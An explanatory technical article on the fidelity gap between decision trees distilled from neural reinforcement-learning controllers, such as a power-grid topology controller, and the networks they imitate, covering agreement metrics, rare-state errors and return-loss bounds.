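# Fidelity gaps between distilled control policies and their neural teachers

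## What is a distilled control policy, and how is it used?

A distilled control policy is a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program that imitates a neural network trained to control something, such as a power grid, a building's heating or a vehicle. The network may do the job very well, but nobody can work out its decisions by reading its weights. With a tree, people can check each branch, dispute its choices, and sometimes prove mathematically that it never does a particular harmful thing. The imitation is rarely perfect, and the fidelity gap is the set of situations in which the tree and the network choose different actions.

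### A controller for a small power grid

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to run a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads (points where customers draw power). Each line, generator and load at a substation attaches to one of two busbars, metal bars that connect everything attached to them. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the paths open to the current, which can relieve a line close to its thermal limit without cutting off any customers. Such controllers are usually allowed to rearrange only one substation per step, which *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) attributes to the limits of real grid operation.

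Every five minutes the controller receives the *state* of the grid, a long list of numbers: the load on each line relative to its limit, the output of each generator, the demand at each load, the busbar that each element sits on, and a few timers. It returns an *action*, one of 219 possible switching operations. A *policy* is any rule that maps each state to an action, so both a neural network and a tree can be policies. An *episode* is one run of the simulation. Here it lasts at most 6,048 steps, about three weeks, and stops early if the grid fails.

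Most of those steps need no action. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes an agent that never changes the grid as already robust most of the time. The remaining steps can be dangerous because one overload can lead to others. Under the simulator's rules, as described in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021), a line whose current exceeds the limit for three steps (fifteen minutes) disconnects automatically and can't be reconnected for another twelve steps. Its power shifts onto other lines, which may then overload too. Some experiments also simulate breakdowns. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), a simulated opponent disconnects lines at random from a fixed list to mimic the unplanned outages that operators face.

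At each step the controller collects a *reward*, a number that is higher when the grid is safe and has spare capacity and lower when lines overload. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. During training, later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the undiscounted total. Dmitruka and Freivalds used 0.99, so a reward one hour away counts about 89% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a day away about 6% as much.

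The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy from then on. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives this standard definition. In what follows, the given policy is always the network's. In an invented example, every sensible action on a quiet night might have a Q-value near 5,000, and a poor choice would barely reduce the return. When a line is two steps into an overload, the right switch might still have a Q-value of 4,800 and every other action 300, because every other action ends in a blackout. A *critical state* is one like this, where the choice of action makes a large difference to safety or later reward.

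### From network to tree

The grid network has two hidden layers of 256 units each. It takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each of the 219 actions, and the most probable action counts as its choice. The network has well over 100,000 weights, including 65,536 between the two hidden layers, and an engineer would learn nothing from looking at any one of them.

A decision tree gets from state to action by a chain of simple tests. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write each test as $x_i \le t$, which checks whether feature $i$ of the state is at or below the threshold $t$. The path goes left if it is and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. The tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds obtained first tests which busbar element 8 is on. It has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, so a person can trace any decision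 by hand in at most 18 tests.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple procedure for producing such a tree. The first step is to run the *teacher* (the trained network) in the simulator and record every state it meets, together with the action it chooses there. The second is to fit a tree to these pairs, as in any other classification task. A single pass of this kind is called behaviour cloning. More elaborate schemes also collect states while the tree itself is choosing the actions.

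The usual algorithm, CART, fits the tree greedily. It starts from a single leaf and keeps splitting, each time choosing the feature and threshold that leave the recorded actions least mixed on either side. A common measure of this mixing is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the share of samples at a node that have action $a$. If 90 of 100 samples have one action and 10 have another, the impurity is 0.18, and a test that separated the two groups perfectly would bring it to zero. Each leaf outputs the most common action among its samples.

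Whoever builds the tree also has to decide when to stop splitting, since more splits capture more detail but make the tree harder to read. Dmitruka and Freivalds capped their tree at 100 leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves to approximate how easy a tree is to read, and prunes in steps, measuring the reward at each one. With either approach, the finished tree may only coarsely approximate what the network does.

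### Where the idea came from

Extracting decision trees from neural networks predates deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that generates inputs, queries a trained network on them, and builds a tree from the outputs. They applied it to classifiers, including ones for heart disease and DNA sequences, to help people understand what the networks had learned.

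Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, then applied the method to a control problem. His teacher was a network, built by other researchers and trained by reinforcement learning, that dispatched four elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building. It decided only whether a car should stop at the next floor or continue. Craven ran it for 30 simulated hours, saved 16,623 state-action pairs and extracted a tree with just four internal nodes.

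In a separate line of work aimed at speed, Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained a small model in 2006 to reproduce the outputs of a large collection of models. They called this model compression; "distillation" is a later name for much the same thing. The small model could be another neural network, no easier to read than its teachers. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, combined compression with tree extraction in VIPER, an algorithm that turns a control network into a tree small enough for proof software to handle. The approach has since become common. Saulières counts 34 works that learn a readable substitute for an agent's opaque policy, half of which use a decision tree.

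### Action agreement

Nearly all of this work reports some version of the same number. Let $f$ be the network, $T$ the tree and $X$ a set of test states. *Action agreement*, which is what most authors mean by "fidelity", is

$$A(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[\,T(x) = f(x)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions are identical and 0 if they differ. (When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, exact matches hardly ever happen, and researchers use the mean squared difference instead.)

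Craven and Shavlik measured a tree's agreement with its network separately from its accuracy. On one of their DNA tasks, the tree classified 87.6% of test cases correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. A controller's actions can't be checked against correct labels, so the nearest counterpart to accuracy is the return the tree would collect if it controlled the system.

The formula is an average over $X$, so the result depends on which states are in $X$. Craven tested the same elevator tree against the same network under three traffic patterns. Agreement was 89.4% when passengers only travelled down, 90.8% with traffic in both directions, and 91.9% with the upward traffic doubled. These figures differ because the mix of states changed. That mix is the *state distribution*, meaning how often each state occurs when a given policy is in control, and an agreement figure is close to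 meaningless without it.

Craven also found that the mismatches clustered in states where stopping and continuing had nearly equal Q-values. When one action was clearly better, the tree almost always matched the network. A disagreement rate of around 10% would therefore probably do little harm to performance in that building, but he compared the choices only on recorded states and never let the tree run the elevators.

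The grid tree's 78.3% agreement with the network cannot be compared directly with the elevator tree's higher figures, because the two trees were tested on different kinds of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. Their figure is therefore a *conditional fidelity*, which is agreement within a named class of states, in this case stressed ones. The elevator figures average over all the states that came up.

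Splitting the test states into classes makes the relation exact. If class $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the test states, and agreement within it is $A_k$, then

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

Suppose 98% of states are routine and the tree matches the network in all of them, while 2% are critical and the tree matches in half. Overall agreement is then 0.98 + 0.01, or 99%. A second tree could match in every critical state, differ in about one routine state in a hundred, and also reach 99%. Anyone choosing between the two for a control room would want to know which one differs from the network in critical states, and overall agreement doesn't show this.

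### Replacing the network, or explaining it

People build distilled policies for two purposes, and a disagreement means something different in each.

In *replacement use*, the tree takes control, and the network is used only in training, to explore the simulator and generate examples. Dmitruka and Freivalds intend this use for their grid tree, as do Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama for VIPER. The tree that people inspect is the one that runs, so engineers can read the rules that determine the switching. When the tree and the network disagree, the grid gets a different action from the one the network would have chosen. This action isn't necessarily worse, and the grid tree kept the simulated grid running longer than its teacher did. Agreement with the teacher is at most a means to the operator's goal of keeping the power on.

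In *explanation use*, the network stays in control and the tree explains its behaviour. Bastani, Kim and Bastani argue that the complex model can stay in production while an analyst inspects the tree to find the model's defects, as long as the approximation is good. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent's policy into a tree and has a language model write explanations based on it, so a wrong branch could lead to a fluent but wrong explanation.

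When the tree is used only to explain the network, a disagreement between them doesn't affect the grid, because the network's action is carried out regardless. But it can mislead people about what the network does. Suppose a line overloads and the network rearranges substation 3. An engineer who consults the tree reaches a leaf that rearranges substation 8, and wrongly logs that as the controller's action, along with the tree's reasons for it. Before deployment, an auditor who approves the tree is approving a different controller from the one that will run, and may miss dangerous behavior that occurs only in states where the two disagree. Engineers may also find a bad branch in the tree and try to repair a fault that the network never had.

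Replacing a teacher and explaining it call for different standards. If a distilled tree chooses better than its teacher in some emergency, that makes it a better replacement but an inaccurate explanation of what the teacher would do. A team can still build one tree for both uses and report a single agreement figure.

### How 99% can go with failure

Matching the network in 99% of steps may not be enough for either purpose. In a three-week grid episode, the other 1% is about 60 steps, or five hours, and an overloaded line disconnects after fifteen minutes. If the network leaves the grid alone in 99 steps out of 100, a tree with a single leaf marked *do nothing* scores 99% but misses every intervention the network would have made.

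Idle steps are not the only reason an imitator can agree closely with its teacher and still earn a low return. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama construct a small decision problem that works like a corridor. The teacher walks left and turns off at one junction towards a reward. The imitator walks left everywhere, so it misses the turn and collects nothing. In a version 99 steps long, the two differ at a single step if the idle steps after the end count as agreement. Agreement is therefore 99%, but the imitator's return is zero, compared with 99 for the teacher.

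The researchers also ran into a real instance with a 31-node tree that had learned from a network to play a toy version of the video game Pong. The tree played perfectly in tests, but proof software then found that it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The network did not have that fault, though the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

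## Why do distilled policies diverge from their teachers in rare states?

Disagreements between a tree and its network tend to occur in rare states, like the toy Pong tree's fault near the edge of the screen. There are four reasons for this. The fitting procedure gives every recorded state the same weight and can use only a limited number of leaves. The recordings contain few dangerous states. Some of the network's rules can't be written as a compact tree. And a tree can rely on a signal that usually, but not always, accompanies the one the network responds to. The tree is not necessarily wrong when the two disagree, because the network's own action in a state it rarely met in training may be little better than a guess.

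### Limited leaves and equal weights

Suppose a recording contains 10,000 grid states, 20 of them emergencies. A tree has used 99 of its 100 permitted leaves, so it can make only one more split. It still differs from the network in 220 states, all in two leaves marked *do nothing*. Leaf A holds 2,000 routine states, and in 200 of them the network rearranges substation 3 to gain a little spare capacity. Leaf B holds 1,000 states, including all 20 emergencies, in which the network rearranges substation 8 to prevent a blackout. Suppose also that, in either leaf, a single test would perfectly separate the states where the network acts from those where it does nothing.

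| Last split | Routine errors left | Emergency errors left | Agreement | Fall in impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 97.8% | – |
| Leaf A | 0 | 20 | 99.8% | 0.0360 |
| Leaf B | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0.0039 |

A procedure that minimises errors will split leaf A. The finished tree agrees with the network in 99.8% of states but is wrong in every emergency.

CART doesn't count errors, though. It looks at how far a split reduces the Gini impurity. For a node $t$ with $n$ samples that splits into a left part $l$ and a right part $r$, *A Novel Splitting Criterion Inspired by Geometric Mean Metric Learning* (2022) gives the reduction as

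$$IR = G(t) - \frac{n_l}{n}\,G(l) - \frac{n_r}{n}\,G(r)$$

When there is a cap on leaves, scikit-learn, the software library behind the grid tree, multiplies each node's impurity reduction by the node's share of all samples and makes the split with the largest result first. Leaf A has an impurity of 0.18 and a fifth of the samples, so a perfect split there gains 0.036. Leaf B has an impurity of 0.0392 and a tenth of the samples, so a perfect split there gains 0.0039. The gain from the routine split, at leaf A, is about nine times as large, close to the ten-to-one ratio from a plain error count.

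In the example, a perfect split gains less from separating the emergencies than from fixing the routine errors, whatever the leaf sizes. If $m$ of the $n$ samples in a leaf require the less common of two actions, a perfect split gains $2m(1 - m/n)/N$, where $N$ is the total number of samples. Since $m$ is at most half of $n$, the numerator lies between $m$ and $2m$. The gain is therefore at most $40/N$ for 20 emergencies and at least $200/N$ for 200 routine errors.

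The formula does not account for the consequences of errors. Suppose each routine error reduces return by one unit and each emergency error reduces it by 4,500, the difference between the right switch and the others in the earlier example of a critical state. Then the 200 routine errors reduce return by 200 in total, and the 20 emergency errors reduce it by 90,000.

Impurity can rank splits when error alone cannot. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this happens often, because a split changes the error only if it changes some leaf's majority action. Suppose a leaf with 90 samples of one action and 10 of another is split into a pure group of 60 and a mixed group of 30 and 10. The tree makes ten errors before and after, but the impurity falls from 0.18 to 0.15, and a later split can separate the two actions in the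 mixed group. CART is therefore better at isolating a rare action than a tree that splits on error counts, provided it has enough leaves. When leaves are limited, it still corrects the common errors first. *Hellinger Distance Trees for Imbalanced Streams* (2014) describes a similar bias in information gain, another popular criterion, which favours whichever feature describes the most instances.

Imitation can fail to find a good small tree even when one exists. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) computed trees of a fixed size that maximise return directly, with no teacher to imitate. On eight of 13 small problems, their trees with seven decision nodes came close to the best possible policy of any size. VIPER, which fits its trees by imitation, did significantly worse at the same size. Vos and Verwer attribute this to the way an imitating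 tree uses leaves to copy the teacher in states that the tree itself will never reach.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes an algorithm that removes nodes from finished trees. It counts how often each node is used while the tree is in control, then deletes the least-used nodes first, on the assumption that they matter less. Some rarely used nodes turned out to be crucial to the reward, so the algorithm runs the tree again after each batch of deletions and reverses any batch that lowers the reward too much.

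The grid tree has too few leaves to reproduce every action its teacher used. In the stressed states that Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded, the network used 149 different actions, so a tree with 100 leaves and one action per leaf must leave out at least 49. Some of the 149 probably appeared only by chance, because the researchers sampled the recorded actions from the network's probabilities. The largest leaf visible near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and selects the network's most common switch. Most of the smaller leaves visible there select its second most common.

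### Few emergencies in the recordings

The worked example included 20 emergencies, but recordings of a competent teacher may contain hardly any, because its training rewarded it for staying out of trouble. Suppose the network lets an overload reach its second step once in 50,000 steps, or about once in eight three-week episodes of recordings. If the tree's mistakes cause one every 500 steps, it will face a dozen per episode once it is in control, a hundred times the rate in its training data.

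The student is trained on states reached by the teacher's actions but has to handle states reached by its own. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this mismatch a fundamental problem of imitation. One wrong action can lead the student to states where further wrong actions are more likely.

A decision tree assigns every state to a leaf and returns that leaf's action, with no signal that a state is unlike those in the training data. For example, one leaf might cover all states in which a certain power line is loaded above 90% of its limit, even though every training example in that leaf lay between 90% and 95%. At 130%, the tree would still return the action learned from those much milder cases.

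Training examples are also noisier in rare states. For each stressed state, Dmitruka and Freivalds stored three actions drawn from the network's probabilities, rather than only the most probable action. If the network gives one switch a probability of 60% and another 40%, the less probable switch is drawn at least twice about 35% of the time. In a common situation, this noise averages out over hundreds of similar states, but an isolated state has only its own three draws. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the same noise explains why a random forest, which combined the outputs of 100 trees and had 190,628 nodes in all, matched the network's top choice in only 63.3% of test states, against 78.3% for the single tree. The forest may have used its extra capacity to fit contradictory examples.

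A comparison by Li and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the missing states. VIPER normally lets the tree play and records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. When the researchers instead recorded only the network's own games of Pong, with the same limit on tree size, the resulting tree scored −7.6 on a scale from −21 to 21. The best trees scored 21, even though the researchers describe the weaker tree's fidelity as equivalent.

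But another tree fitted to the network's own games did about as well as standard VIPER when it used a different splitting rule, based on how much return each wrong action would lose. The recorded games evidently held enough information about the dangerous positions. Performance suffered from the combination of thin data and a fitting rule that made poor use of it.

When the tree is used only to explain the network, its mistakes can't push the grid into rare states. The two diverge when an outside event does, such as a storm that takes down two lines at once. The tree's explanation is then based on almost no examples, just when an operator has good reason to consult it.

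### Rules that do not fit the form of a tree

Some disagreements would remain even with plentiful recordings, because an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time and so can only draw boundaries parallel to an axis. Suppose the network switches whenever the loads on two lines, each scaled from 0 to 1, add up to more than 1. Plotted with one load on each axis, that boundary is a diagonal, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase. If the tree cuts one axis into $k$ equal strips and places one step in each, it needs $2k$ leaves. If all combinations of load are equally common, it disagrees with the network in a share $1/(4k)$ of states. A hundred leaves bring the disagreement down to 0.5%, and halving that takes another hundred. A boundary based on the sum of ten loads would be far harder to approximate, because the staircase would have to follow a surface in ten dimensions.

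An *oblique* tree can test a weighted sum of features, so it would need only two leaves for this rule. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds such trees and illustrates their advantage with a curved boundary that requires many more splits in an ordinary tree.

Many staircase errors are harmless because the two actions usually have nearly equal Q-values at the boundary where a good network switches between them. Craven found most of the elevator tree's mismatches at such boundaries. The harmful errors occur at boundaries where the consequences change abruptly. For example, a line disconnects if it stays at 101% of its limit but not if it stays at 99%. If the sum of two flows determines whether the line exceeds its limit, a slightly misplaced step can cause it to disconnect.

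Leaves are also limited because each one normally returns a fixed action. This works for choosing among 219 switches but not for setting a steering angle. If the network turns the wheel smoothly from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right as a car drifts across its lane, a tree with ten equal leaves turns it in two-degree jumps and is off by up to one degree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues put a small linear formula in each leaf instead. On a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two such formulas were enough to match the network's performance.

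Across their nine control tasks, ordinary trees sometimes earned less than 75% of the network's reward. One of those tasks is balancing a jointed double pendulum, where the researchers think small deviations in the action quickly upset the balance. Their own method matched or beat ordinary trees on every task. But it changes both the tests and the leaves, so this comparison can't show which of the two limits lowered the reward.

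Adding leaves can recover some of the reward lost by using a decision tree. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* had at most 1,024 leaves and earned a reward of 5,023, against the network's 8,898. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes from another HalfCheetah network, and it earned 4,014 against 4,189. The teachers differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the larger tree kept about 96% of its teacher's reward and the smaller ones 56%, though the larger tree is too big for anyone to read in practice.

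Adding leaves to a tree does not help when the tree lacks a feature that the network uses. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020), trees imitating a simulated driving policy levelled off at about 97.5% accuracy because the policy was not a tree. Trees without information about junctions were less accurate.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) works out what a student learns when its teacher can see more than it can. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only a few cells ahead, so the teacher seems to go left half the time and right half the time for no reason. The best imitation is to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there would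 be much quicker, but the teacher never demonstrates it.

An ordinary tree returns one action per leaf, so it would pick whichever direction was more common in the recordings. When a feature is missing, the tree's choice therefore depends on how often each action occurs. Suppose a grid tree had no access to the timer that counts down to a line's disconnection, so it could not distinguish the first minutes of an overload from the last. If the network waits in 95% of such states and switches only when time is nearly up, the tree will wait every time.

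### Signals that usually move together

A tree may have every feature it needs and still split on the wrong one. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car learns to brake when the light is on. This works very well on the recordings, but when a pedestrian steps out on a real road, nobody has braked yet, so the light is off and the car doesn't brake.

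The mistake is easy to miss in the recordings because it affects few frames. In a hypothetical drive where each stop lasts 30 frames and braking takes up a tenth of the time, copying the light is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, or two frames in every 300. The rule agrees with the driver in 99.3% of frames, yet it is wrong every time the driver starts to brake. CART would very probably split on the light first, since few other tests could reduce impurity as much.

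De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in several games and control tasks by adding the previous action to what the student could observe. They compared these students with others that had the same architecture and demonstrations but couldn't see the previous action. In Pong, the students that saw the previous action predicted held-out teacher actions more accurately but earned lower rewards in play. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a student that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better, but covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions. All these students were neural networks, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to trees. The test also isolates one cause more cleanly than most of the newer experiments do.

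The algebra is simple. *CIVIL* (2025), a method for teaching robots from human demonstrations, has the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training, so that a robot may learn to track the bowl. Call the cup's position $x$ and the bowl's $y$, and suppose the right action is simply $x$. If $y = x$ in every recording, then every rule of the form

$$a = w_1 x + w_2 y, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

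fits perfectly, and the data can't tell them apart. Once somebody moves the bowl, the rule is off by $w_2(y - x)$. A tree faces the same ambiguity as a tie between two splits, which scikit-learn breaks at random. The grid tree may carry a risk of this kind, since it relies mainly on busbar positions while its network relies mainly on line loading.

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a tree learned from a large language model which recovery action to take when something blocks a route. Waiting looked like a good rule because pedestrians move on by themselves, and a judge that was given only the eventual progress kept reinforcing it. The rule failed when an obstacle stayed put, because waiting had coincided with the route clearing in the common case but had not caused it.

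When a tree is used to explain a network, substitute signals do harm even where the actions match. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that an explanation can reach high fidelity while using entirely different features from the model it describes. In its example, a classifier uses race and gender, but the explanation mentions neither and cites prior jail terms instead. Conversely, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns, in discussing the criminal-risk score COMPAS, that race may matter in an explanatory model without mattering in the original. An auditor who trusts the tree's reasons will then expect the wrong behaviour from the network once the features are no longer correlated.

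### When the network is the one in error

So far the teacher network has been the standard for judging the distilled policy, but it can be a poor standard in rare states. Reinforcement learning adjusts the teacher's weights using the states that come up in training, so the teacher's output in any other state is a by-product of those adjustments.

After Dmitruka and Freivalds trained the grid network for 200,000 steps, its probabilities were still spread over several actions. Their entropy had fallen from about 5.35 to 1.40, which is about what an even choice among four actions would give. They suggest this is one reason the tree outperformed its teacher, since the tree is deterministic and the network could draw a poor action when several had similar probabilities.

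Other students have also outperformed their teachers. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the tree in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* scored 233 on average and its network 149, possibly because the network had overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) distilled a small driving network into a controller with built-in safety constraints, and the failure rate in the CARLA driving simulator fell from 0.245 to 0.180. That student isn't a readable tree, and its improvement came from the constraints. Still, anyone who measured only action agreement would have counted both improvements as errors.

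Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used distilled rules to look for faults in the network. They took a rule from one region of the state space, mirrored it, and let it override the network in the mirror-image region. A consistent controller should gain nothing from this. On HalfCheetah, 14% of the overrides raised the return, by at most 2.9%. The gains were small, but the network evidently handled some situations worse than their mirror images.

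Disagreement in a state that neither policy would ever reach is weak evidence about either of them. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) compared trees with a network that balances a pole on a cart, using an evenly spaced grid of states that covered a wide range of positions and angles. But every episode begins with the pole almost upright, and a good controller keeps it there. The researchers suggest that this may be why agreement on the grid had no obvious connection with performance for some of their trees.

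When a distilled policy and its teacher disagree about an action, asking the teacher again doesn't show which action is better. That takes evidence from outside both policies, such as a simulation that starts from the disputed state and tries each action in turn. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, the system could discard a bad rule after replaying the situation with a different action, but the language model sometimes proposed the same rule again. A network's estimates of future reward aren't independent evidence either, because they come from the same training as its actions. The grid network's estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation in returns by the end of training.

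## How much harm can a small rate of disagreement do?

A tree that disagrees with its network in 1% of steps may lose none of the return or all of it, depending on how harmful each disagreement is and whether the tree can recover afterwards. An exact formula for the loss exists, but it requires Q-values. Formulas that need only the rate of disagreement guarantee very little at the rates people usually report.

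### The exact loss of return

Suppose a tree $T$ replaces a network $f$ for episodes of $H$ steps. Let $J(f)$ and $J(T)$ be their average returns, without discounting. Let $V_t(s)$ be the network's *value* in state $s$ at step $t$, which is the return it would collect on average from there to the end. Bastani and colleagues prove, as their Lemma 2.1, that

$$J(f) - J(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{T}}\big[\,V_t(s) - Q_t(s, T(s))\,\big]$$

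Here $d_t^T$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when the tree has been in control from the start, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those states. Each step contributes the network's value minus the Q-value of the tree's action, and the total loss is the sum of these differences along the tree's path.

The proof compares runs in which the tree controls the first few steps and the network controls the rest. If one run has $t-1$ tree steps and another has $t$, the tree controls both before step $t$, so both reach each state $s$ at that step equally often. The network chooses the action at step $t$ in the first run, the tree chooses it in the second, and the network then finishes both. The second run's return is therefore lower by $V_t(s) - Q_t(s, T(s))$ on average. Adding these differences from $t = 1$ to $t = H$ gives the gap between the network's return and the tree's. *A Reduction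 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the same argument. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) credits the general result, which holds for any two policies, to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford.

The sum includes the tree's later mistakes, even though every Q-value assumes the network takes over after a single wrong action, which never happens in replacement use. Each later mistake enters the sum separately, at the step where the tree makes it.

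If the network always takes the same action in a given state, steps where the two policies match contribute zero. One mistake in the critical state from the earlier example does as much harm as 4,500 routine mistakes of one unit each.

Some terms in the sum can be negative, because $V_t(s)$ is the value of the action the network would choose, which may not be the best one. If the network would choose an action with a Q-value of 4,000 and the tree chooses one with 4,800, the tree gains 800. For any tree that beats its teacher, such as the LunarLander tree, the gains must outweigh the losses.

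A tree can have the same return as its network and still do serious harm, because gains and losses cancel. For example, it might gain one unit over the network in each of 4,500 routine states, then lose 4,500 units by causing one blackout. To track only blackouts, one can apply the lemma to a reward that is −1 for an episode with a blackout and 0 for any other. The average return is then minus the probability of a blackout, so the lemma gives the exact change in that probability.

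Discounting can also hide harm. In the discounted version of the lemma, the term for step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With the grid network's $\gamma$ of 0.99, a blackout in the third week would add practically nothing to the loss.

### When the better policy has the lower agreement

In the corridor that Bastani and colleagues constructed, an imitator matched its teacher 99% of the time and earned nothing. The corridor extends in both directions from the starting cell. Suppose it has 99 cells on each side and a time limit of 300 steps. A door off cell 98 on the left leads to a reward of 300. The last cell on the right holds a slightly smaller reward, $300 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends when the agent goes through the door or reaches either end of the corridor. The teacher network walks left and goes through the door.

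One imitator always walks left, and another always walks right. Each visits 100 states before its episode finishes, and the table counts only those.

| Imitator | States where it matches the network | Loss of return | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 99 of 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 100 | $\alpha$ | $300 - \alpha$ |

Lemma 2.1 explains both losses. The imitator that walks left makes its one mistake at the door, where the network's value is 300 but the Q-value of walking on is zero.

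The imitator that walks right makes 99 mistakes, but the first 98 don't reduce the reward that is still attainable. After any of them, the network could take over, turn round and reach the door in time. Even from cell 98 on the right, the walk back through the door takes 197 steps, for a total of 295. The 99th mistake, the step into the last cell, gives up the larger reward for the smaller one and lowers the total reward by $\alpha$. Only one action is available in the last cell, so the two policies match there. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, this imitator earns 299.5 out of a possible 300.

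Measuring agreement on the network's own path wouldn't change the ranking. The network makes 99 choices on its way through the door. The imitator that walks left matches 98 of them, and the one that walks right matches none. Action agreement ranks the wrong replacement higher because it gives the door the same weight as every other cell.

As an explanation of the network, always walking left correctly predicts nearly every step but not where the network ends up. Always walking right is an excellent replacement for the network but a poor explanation of it by any measure.

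### How errors accumulate over an episode

A team often knows how frequently two policies disagree but not how much the disagreements reduce the total reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the disagreement rate, which is one minus the action agreement, averaged over all steps of complete episodes. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so that an episode of $H$ steps can earn at most $H$. The maximum loss depends on which policy's episodes are used to measure $\varepsilon$.

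If the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ is measured on states that the tree itself visits, the tree disagrees with its teacher $H\varepsilon$ times on average in an episode of $H$ steps. If no single disagreement can add more than $u$ to the loss, the total loss is at most $uH\varepsilon$ by Lemma 2.1, as Ross and colleagues show. For fixed $u$ and $\varepsilon$, this bound grows linearly with the length of the episode.

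If $\varepsilon$ is measured on the network's recordings, it doesn't measure what the tree does after its first mistake. In the worst case, the tree then loses all the remaining reward, which may be as much as $H$. An episode contains $H\varepsilon$ disagreements on average, so the chance that it contains any is at most $H\varepsilon$. The expected loss can therefore reach $H \times H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$, which quadruples when the episode doubles in length. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and it can occur in problems with only three states.

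In an invented example, a car starts each 100-step episode on one of ten driveways, picked at random, and earns one unit for every step it spends on the road. The network always turns onto the road. The tree does the same from nine of the driveways, but from the tenth it drives into a field and stays there. In the network's recordings, the two policies differ once in ten episodes, or once in 1,000 steps, so agreement is 99.9%. Yet the tree loses an average of 10 units out of 100, which is exactly $H^2\varepsilon$. If the episodes were 200 steps long and agreement stayed at 99.9%, the tree would drive into the field from two driveways in ten and lose an average of 40 units out of 200.

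The rate of disagreement on the tree's own states depends on the kind of field. Suppose first that the network would drive straight back onto the road from the field. The tree then disagrees with it at every step of a bad episode, which raises the disagreement rate from 0.1% to 10%. Each disagreement adds one unit of harm, because the network could have been back on the road one step sooner. The linear bound is $1 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 10$ units.

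Now suppose the field is a swamp that no policy can leave, and both policies spin the wheels there. They disagree only at the driveway, so the disagreement rate is 0.1% on either policy's states, but that one mistake loses 100 units. The linear bound gives $100 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 10$ units again.

Linear growth therefore depends on whether the teacher could recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues point out that $u$ stays small when the teacher could return to its usual states within a few steps. Bastani and colleagues point to critical states, in which one wrong action loses all later reward. In those states, $u$ grows with the length of the episode, so the linear bound becomes quadratic too. In a power grid, a controller can reverse an unnecessary switch a few steps later, but a blackout ends the episode.

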